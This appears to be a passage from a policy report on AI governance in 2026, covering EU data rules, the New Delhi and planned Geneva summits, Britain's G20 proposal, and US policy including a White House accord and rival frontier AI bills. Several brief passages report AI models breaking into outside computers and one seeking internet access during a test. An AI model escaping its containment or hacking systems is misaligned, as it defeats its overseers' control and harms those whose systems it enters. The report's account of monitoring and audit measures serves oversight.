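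The Commission's narrower definition of personal data met the most resistance. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Council rejected the new definition but brought back part of its effect through the rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. If a hospital sold coded patient records to an AI developer that could not identify the patients, the records would not count as personal data for the developer, but they would count again if the developer passed them to someone who could identify the patients.

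Companies would also have to report a data breach to the authorities only if it probably poses a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. At present they must report every breach unless it is unlikely to pose any risk.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany was less concerned about privacy than about trade secrets, which its government thought the text protected too weakly, Cornelißen reports. Rudl adds that it had wanted an impact assessment first. Parliament plans to agree its position in February 2027, and in October its political groups still disagreed widely, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Negotiations with the Council can start only once Parliament has agreed its position, so the GDPR will not change until well into 2027 at the earliest.

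## The New Delhi summit of February 2026 and the plans for Geneva in 2027

The fourth AI summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, while the EU was still negotiating the delay to its high-risk rules. It was the first in the Global South. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China and Russia. The declaration does not use the words "safety" or "risk".

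### Seven pillars and no obligations

The Declaration has seven pillars, which India called "chakras". Under each one the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary projects, according to the text in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026):

| Pillar | Projects |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter on wider access to basic AI resources |
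| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International network of research institutions |
| Social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers; guide to workforce development |
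| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI; guide to infrastructure |

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the Declaration. The signatories promise no money, set no deadlines and do not say who will check whether anyone uses the projects. Some of the projects could be useful. For example, a health ministry that wants software for reading X-rays could look in the Global AI Impact Commons for a system that already works in a similar country. But the collection would have to be kept up to date, and the Declaration does not make anyone responsible for this.

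The Declaration calls its third pillar "secure and trusted AI", although the working group behind it was called "safe and trusted AI". Britain had made a similar change a year earlier, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation". They also say that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, but do not name any. The Declaration does not mention the Bletchley or Seoul summits, which even the Paris statement had commended.

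Diplomats had settled the declaration's text before the leaders met on 19 February. The Council of the EU sent member governments a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February. Apart from the blanks for the signatories, the final version differs from that draft only in spelling and grammar.

The number of signatories rose over the following weeks. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February. The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 countries and organisations. The totals are compatible if a few governments signed late.

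### Why the United States signed

The most likely reason is the wording. In Paris, the US had reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation, references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment, and any mention of the United Nations. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the UN or use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", both of which were in the title of the Paris text. It acknowledges AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, but in response only stresses the importance of energy-efficient AI systems. It still calls for international cooperation, but "while respecting national sovereignty".

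Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, rejected central oversight of AI at the same summit. His position is consistent with the US signature on the Declaration, which creates no oversight. Washington still held this position in September, when a White House official said the US would press other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*.

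Diplomacy may also have encouraged the US to endorse the declaration. India used the summit to join Pax Silica, a US-led technology partnership, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described as a sign that relations were recovering from a dispute over Indian purchases of Russian oil. Refusing the host's declaration in the same week would have been awkward. But the US had been willing to offend its partners at the Paris summit, so the declaration's weak wording was probably the more important factor.

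The American signature is therefore poor evidence of renewed interest in cooperation on AI safety. Only weeks earlier, the US had declined to support the second International AI Safety Report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the report that safety and security "remain critical priorities" and that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature". The Declaration that his government presented two weeks later contains neither point. India seems to have preferred a text that everyone could sign, although no public record of the negotiations shows who asked for which changes.

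### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI companies. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven participants. Seven had signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, are Indian.

One promise is to analyse how people use AI and to publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form. The Indian ministry wanted evidence on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. If a developer reported that Indian accountants had begun to hand whole tax returns to its model, a government could adjust its training programmes before the effect showed up in employment statistics. But each company decides what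 to measure and publish, and has little reason to draw attention to jobs its product has replaced.

The companies also promised to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first commitment of its kind and credits years of work by language researchers and campaigners, but notes that it is not binding. Companies have a commercial reason to keep it, since India has a huge market of people who do not use English.

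Language testing also matters for safety, although the summit presented it mainly as a question of access. A model that refuses to help with a weapon in English might answer the same question in Tamil. In its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes emerging evidence that safety performance can get worse outside English. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Nobody yet knows whether the fault lies in the models, in the filters that companies add to their products, or in both. The brief therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a developer needs to know which one failed before fixing the problem.

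In New Delhi, companies agreed only to measure and publish things, so a company can keep both promises and still release any model it likes. In Seoul, companies had said they would hold a model back if they could not reduce its severe risks far enough. The Seoul promise is harder to check, though, because few outsiders have the access needed to judge whether a company has kept a severe risk below its own threshold, while they can easily see whether it has published a usage report.

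### How much money India attracted

Fortune put the investment linked to the summit at $200 billion. Oneindia's *New Delhi Declaration On AI Adopted* (2026) reported more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. Both figures are totals of promises, and adding them would count much of the money twice. A cautious estimate is that companies promised at least $200 billion, over periods that vary by company.

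Microsoft's pledge shows why the totals are so uncertain. The company said it was on track to spend $50 billion on AI for poorer countries by 2030. India is only one of those countries, so a total that includes the full sum overstates what India will get. The phrase "on track" also suggests that Microsoft had planned some of this spending before the summit.

No government can enforce these promises, as with the pledges in Paris and those behind InvestAI. India's own plan was smaller but easier to check. The government said it would add more than 20,000 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, to the 38,000 it already offered through a public computing portal.

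### The trade fair and the wider membership

Much of the criticism concerned the prominence of business at the summit. More than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries showed products at an expo next to the political meetings. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that India, like France before it, had treated the summit mainly as a trade event. Another article objected that company heads had their own leaders' session and round table, while trade unions and human rights groups had no comparable platform.

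The summit was also poorly organised. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* covers the disorder along with the pledges, and Bloomberg reported that a security lockdown before Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit left delegates without food or water. The organisers told one Indian university to leave its stand after a representative presented a Chinese robot dog as the university's own. These episodes embarrassed the host but are hardly a reason to judge the summit's policy a failure.

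A more serious objection is that the summit's outcome left out safety. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces how the summits moved from safety towards the spread of AI and its use for development. The American newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed this as a move away from "theoretical hazards". That description became harder to defend five months after the summit, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

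Supporters of the summit can point to the range of countries involved. EU members made up almost half of the countries that signed in Paris, but less than a third of the 87 on the embassy's list. That list includes twelve African governments, compared with seven in Paris and three at Bletchley. It also includes pairs of countries that rarely endorse the same text, such as Russia and Ukraine or Iran and Israel. More than 100 countries sent delegations, and more than 20 heads of state or government attended. Neither the US nor China sent its president, although NBC News notes that the dates clashed with the Chinese New Year.

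For most of these governments, access to AI was a reasonable priority. A country without data centres or AI companies can use software that works in its own languages, but has little use for a rule on when to halt the training of a frontier model. Some of the practical work on access was funded. Britain, for example, used the summit to promote a computing centre at the University of Cape Town and a project that aims to make AI available in 40 African languages, according to *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) by DSIT, the British technology ministry.

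The wider membership came with a vague text, however. The Declaration gives Kenya or Bangladesh no claim to anything, because the richer signatories did not promise to pay for computing power or training. On access, the summit's main subject, it offers a set of platforms that others have to fill. Even sympathetic observers seem to have read more into the text than it contains. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* praises the Declaration's emphasis on transparency and data about real-world use, but the Declaration mentions neither, and the promise to publish such data comes from the companies.

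### Switzerland's plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swiss President Guy Parmelin made the offer official in New Delhi and said Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). Switzerland had already prepared the bid with India and secured the funding, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026).

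In August 2026, the Swiss government published its plans for the Geneva summit in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI "as a driver of prosperity and progress for all" and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of the preparations. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute but will have no influence on the agenda or the political results, which is a sensible rule after the complaints about the role of companies in New Delhi.

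The word "safe" has returned to a summit programme, but the Swiss priority concerns the use of AI. A summit limited to how customers use AI would miss cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model. The hosts could still include such cases, since the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the framework as open enough to take in new developments. It also invites governments, companies, researchers and civil society to a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva".

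By April 2026, one of the consultations for the Geneva summit had included a round table and drawn 55 written submissions, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, wants developing countries to take part fully and AI governance to work in practice (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). The Swiss have not yet said which agreement or commitments they hope to get from governments and companies. In November the Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey warned that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo (Andrey, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, 2026).

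### The UN's Global Dialogue

Rösti announced the dates of the Geneva summit on 6 July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also held in Geneva. The signatories in Paris had reaffirmed their support for such a dialogue and for a scientific panel to advise it. More than 4,200 people took part, and representatives came from more than 170 countries, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. About half as many countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

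The panel presented its first report there and warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI and its capabilities (IISD (2026)). Governments now have two international scientific assessments of AI, the panel's and the one that came out of Bletchley. They overlap in subject, but the UN report is addressed to all member states and does not depend on the next summit host's interest in safety.

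The Dialogue weakens one argument for broad summits. Countries that were not at Bletchley can now discuss AI at the UN whenever the Dialogue meets, so they no longer depend on the summits for a forum. Rösti, speaking for some forty countries that promote freedom online, asked for the UN process to be open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments, and told the UN to set an example in its own practice. The great powers, however, disagree about what the UN should do. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) compares the Dialogue with the G7 summit at Évian a few weeks earlier, where the heads of frontier AI companies sat at the leaders' table.

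### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

Britain wants to bring safety back to the leaders' level through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first presented the idea in September and offered Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham gave details in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The proposed "Manchester Compact" has four "guardrails":

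- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham, the prime minister, gave his reason after talks with the AI Security Institute and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He said AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. In New Delhi nine months earlier, under a different prime minister, Britain had talked mainly about growth, jobs and public services. Burnham's office said frontier models had since advanced "much faster than anyone expected".

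The guardrails on incidents and independent checks resemble duties that the EU already imposes on developers of the most capable models through the AI Act and its code of practice. A G20 text would extend the principle to more countries but would probably not be binding. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. These should show whether "quick to report" means a fixed deadline, such as five days, or leaves the timing to each company.

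The G20 includes the US, China, India and the EU, so an agreement there would cover the home governments of nearly all frontier developers. But it works by consensus, so any of them could block a deal. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. The American demand for no new oversight bodies need not prevent an agreement, because existing institutes could carry out the checks. Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's expertise. But the US government would still have to accept that someone other than the company decides whether a model is safe enough, and it has not said it would.

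Britain also intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). If the talks fail or drag on, British regulators will gain no new powers over frontier developers in the meantime.

### Would a permanent structure help?

The subject of the summits has changed with each host, and some researchers think a firmer structure would prevent that. In January 2025, before the Paris summit, thirty researchers proposed such a structure in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). They argued that no other forum concentrates on the most capable AI systems and that the series should keep these systems as its core subject.

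Their main proposal is to divide each summit into two tracks. Countries with leading AI capabilities would discuss the risks and governance of advanced AI together with the companies that build it. A much larger group, invited mostly by the host, would work on AI in the public interest. The leading countries would choose hosts by vote, two years ahead, and would agree on an agenda for several years. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, with a small permanent staff. Eighteen months later, several of the same researchers reviewed the results in an update (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*). Compared with the original proposals, New Delhi and the plans that followed it look like this:

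| Proposal of 2025 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate track on advanced AI | None; New Delhi had seven broad pillars |
| Hosts chosen by vote, two years ahead | Hosts known up to 2028; Switzerland volunteered |
| Successive hosts plan together | Switzerland has worked with India and plans to work with the UAE |
| Agenda agreed for several years | Each host still sets its own |
| Small permanent staff | Secretariat still improvised for each summit |
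| Annual summits, with technical meetings in between | 16 months from New Delhi to Geneva; the researchers are still asking for the meetings |
| Regular contact with the UN and the network of safety institutes | Some contact with the UN, but no formal link |

Governments have adopted the easiest proposals, such as naming hosts early, but not those that would limit a host's freedom. The gap between summits has also grown, from about six months before Seoul to nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva, while frontier models have begun to become outdated more quickly.

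Two tracks would have suited the New Delhi summit well. Eighty-seven countries could have endorsed a text on access while a dozen separately discussed testing and incidents, and neither group would have had to weaken its text for the other. A permanent staff could have publicly asked the companies whether they had kept their Seoul commitments, which several were loosening. Outsiders currently have to do this. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, plans to track earlier commitments before the Geneva summit.

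But no structure can make a government discuss a subject it wants to avoid. The track on advanced AI would need the United States to take part, and it opposes new international bodies for AI and could see even a small secretariat as one. Most of the governments that joined in New Delhi may also not accept losing their say over the host to a vote among the leading AI countries. Switzerland could test the idea with little effort by adding a closed session on frontier models to the Geneva programme and asking the UAE to repeat it in 2028.

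## United States policy from the 2023 executive order to the 2026 White House accord

The United States opposes new international bodies for AI and has no general AI law of its own. Presidents have made most federal AI policy through executive orders, which instruct government agencies and can be cancelled immediately by a successor. President Biden used one in October 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump cancelled it in January 2025 and then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2026 Trump's government began to want safeguards of its own. Several companies' models broke into outside computers that summer, and on 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

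### Biden's reporting duty and its repeal

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) two days before the Bletchley summit. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Ten thousand chips that reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about twelve days would need almost four months to reach the American one. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, because even a fairly small one might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and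 computing power.

Developers had to send the government their test results but did not need its permission to release a model, even if the tests revealed a dangerous capability. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes Biden's approach as already "light-touch", which is fair because the order placed one firm duty on developers and relied heavily on voluntary commitments. Revoking it still left the government without a legal right to know who was training the largest models. The American safety institute kept testing models under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but only with the companies' consent.

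### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, with more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen the American position abroad. It had the same priorities as Vance's speech in Paris five months earlier. Agencies were to issue permits for data centres faster and help companies export complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

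The plan still addressed safety. It gave CAISI the job of testing frontier models for national security risks and recommended research into how models work and how to control them, but it placed no new duties on developers. It also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI-related funding, an early sign of the dispute that dominated the following year.

### The attempt to override state laws

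Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws explicitly, with a clause that forbids states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find that a state law is preempted because a company could not obey both it and a federal law. A president cannot override state laws with an executive order alone.

Trump's allies first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. The order also asked Trump's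 advisers to draft a law for Congress that would leave in place state rules on child safety and some other subjects.

The White House has since proposed that Congress preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy.

A developer that sells in all fifty states can reasonably complain that it could face fifty sets of rules. Draghi made the same complaint about Europe. The EU's AI Act also stops national governments from adding most rules of their own, but it replaces them with detailed rules for the whole EU. The ban that the Senate rejected would have removed state rules on advanced models and left almost nothing federal in their place, which helps explain why senators from both parties voted against it.

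### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, are the state laws that matter most to frontier developers. They are very similar because New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had the RAISE Act rewritten to follow SB 53. The version the state legislature first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version omits that prohibition.

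| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Largely the same companies |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
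| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for further violations |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. As under the Seoul commitments, each company writes its own thresholds and safeguards, but California can fine a company that doesn't follow them.

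California defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would therefore probably qualify only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

Illinois followed with SB 315. It differs mainly in requiring independent outside audits, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

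### Washington's interest in testing

The federal government's position began to change in the spring of 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine early versions of their models before release, in tests led by CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on the most powerful models, which IAPP saw as a pivot towards oversight, at least on national security. The order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software vulnerabilities and ways to fix them.

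Companies' participation remained voluntary, and the administration was divided about how far to go. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote a week before the order that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", CGTN reported.

The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to release it. The case for release was good, because without the framework outsiders cannot tell which risks the government looks for or whether it treats competing companies alike. The government may still need to hide the details of a test for biological weapons, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass it.

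### What six companies signed

By September the break-ins had made AI a political problem, with congressional elections due in November. Some company heads were publicly suggesting a slower pace, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September. The next day Trump and the heads of the largest developers signed what the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is its preferred name for AI in general.)

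The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each promised four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the one-page text:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways;
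- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a model in a cybersecurity test starts looking for a way onto the internet, as OpenAI's did in July, the company's monitoring should notice and stop it. If the monitoring fails, the internal team should find out why and repair it, the auditor should check the repair, and the board committee should hear about both. These four layers do not require the company to tell the government or the public about the incident, whereas the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for such reports. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it clearly applies to unreleased models, while lawyers still disagree about whether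 the EU's AI Act does.

All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, but the accord's four layers do not include their Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The accord is stronger on outside checks, which were optional under the Seoul commitments. Microsoft and Amazon also signed in Seoul but are not among the six.

### The deadlines and what happens if a company misses them

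The September text had no dates. The administration's AI task force, which adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, agreed some with the companies on 3 December. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new deadlines:

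| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have a board committee review compliance |

As Stan points out, nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. The auditors also arrive a month before the standards. The White House calls these "minimum internal standards", according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post, so each company seems free to write its own. If a company's standard is weak, an audit showing that the company meets it would not show that its models are safe.

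The accord provides no penalty for a company that fails to do any of this. Trump described it as "morally binding", which safety advocates say is not the same as enforceable (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump could criticise a company in public or treat it less favourably in other government dealings, which may worry firms that need permits and federal contracts. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could also face an ordinary lawsuit for deceiving customers or investors. But if a company openly withdrew, nobody could use the accord to make it continue.

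### The case for self-policing and the case against

Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", and Google's Sundar Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance, too, prefers working with the companies to regulating them.

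The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies keep to the timetable, they will have minimum standards four months after signing, whereas the European standards organisations have been working on theirs since May 2023. European standards are bound to take longer because they have to cover many kinds of products and give legal certainty, but it is also a drawback if a rule arrives only after three generations of models. The signatories also plan to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, which is easier than amending a law.

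*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, includes both support for the accord and criticism of it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the AP that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents, and expected the consequences of such failures to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Dario Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

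Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The record of those earlier promises supports the critics, since several signatories loosened their Seoul frameworks when the original commitments became inconvenient. An outside auditor makes it harder for a company to weaken its commitments unnoticed, but only if the auditor can publish the findings or report them to an authority. Under the accord, the auditor's reports go to the company's board.

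Trump said on the day of the signing that the government would "never stifle the growth" of AI, but the signatories agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress already had a bill to codify them.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a draft of nearly 300 pages, the Great American AI Act, which covered subjects from fraud to the energy use of data centres. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could displace the frontier AI laws of all three states.

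On 23 July the two, with two more members from each party, introduced a shorter bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure Biden used. Restrepo (2026) notes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that officials could adjust the threshold as technology changes. They would probably have to, since better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

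Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. The very largest would also have to hire licensed auditors for continuous assessments. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use by emergency order, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. No current law written for AI gives a federal official this power.

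In return, developers would get one national standard on transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Obernolte's office presents this as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". States would keep their laws on consumer protection and children. Accounts differ on whether the bill would override frontier AI laws that states have already passed. FAI, a Washington think tank that supports the bill, writes that it would take precedence over new state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that it would override existing laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois.

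### Anthropic's rival draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluations and override state laws on frontier AI, but it would give the government much less power:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register and certify themselves |
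| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Stricter rules later | Commerce can write some | Mostly need a new act of Congress |

The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to build its own case for a judge, who would owe no deference to the evaluator or the department. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

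Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the judge would have no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks dangerous models could become harder to stop than they are now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects evaluators without licences to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That seems likely because the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, although the payment may not depend on the result.

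An Anthropic spokesperson said the proposal included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A serious argument for involving a judge is that an official who can shut down a company's main product overnight could misuse that power against a political opponent. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, acknowledges that the executive branch has targeted Anthropic. Hashim also finds the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

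However, Congress could get these advantages without the draft's other limits. It could let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for a longer suspension. It could also license evaluators without giving anyone the power to close a company. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called "not precise enough".

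Neither text is close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared a House committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. California's law remains in force in the meantime.

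### Chip exports and Pax Silica

The government has been much more willing to use binding rules in trade policy. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The Biden administration tightened these controls in 2023 and in its last week published a worldwide system, the AI diffusion rule. The rule exempted 18 close partners and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18, so a data centre in Poland or Portugal would have faced limits that one in France would not.

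The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with it, but kept controls on China, which it applied inconsistently. In April 2025 it stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier rules, and in the summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. Supporters argue that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents reply that computing power is what those developers lack most, and that a payment to the Treasury does not reduce the security risk that justified the controls.

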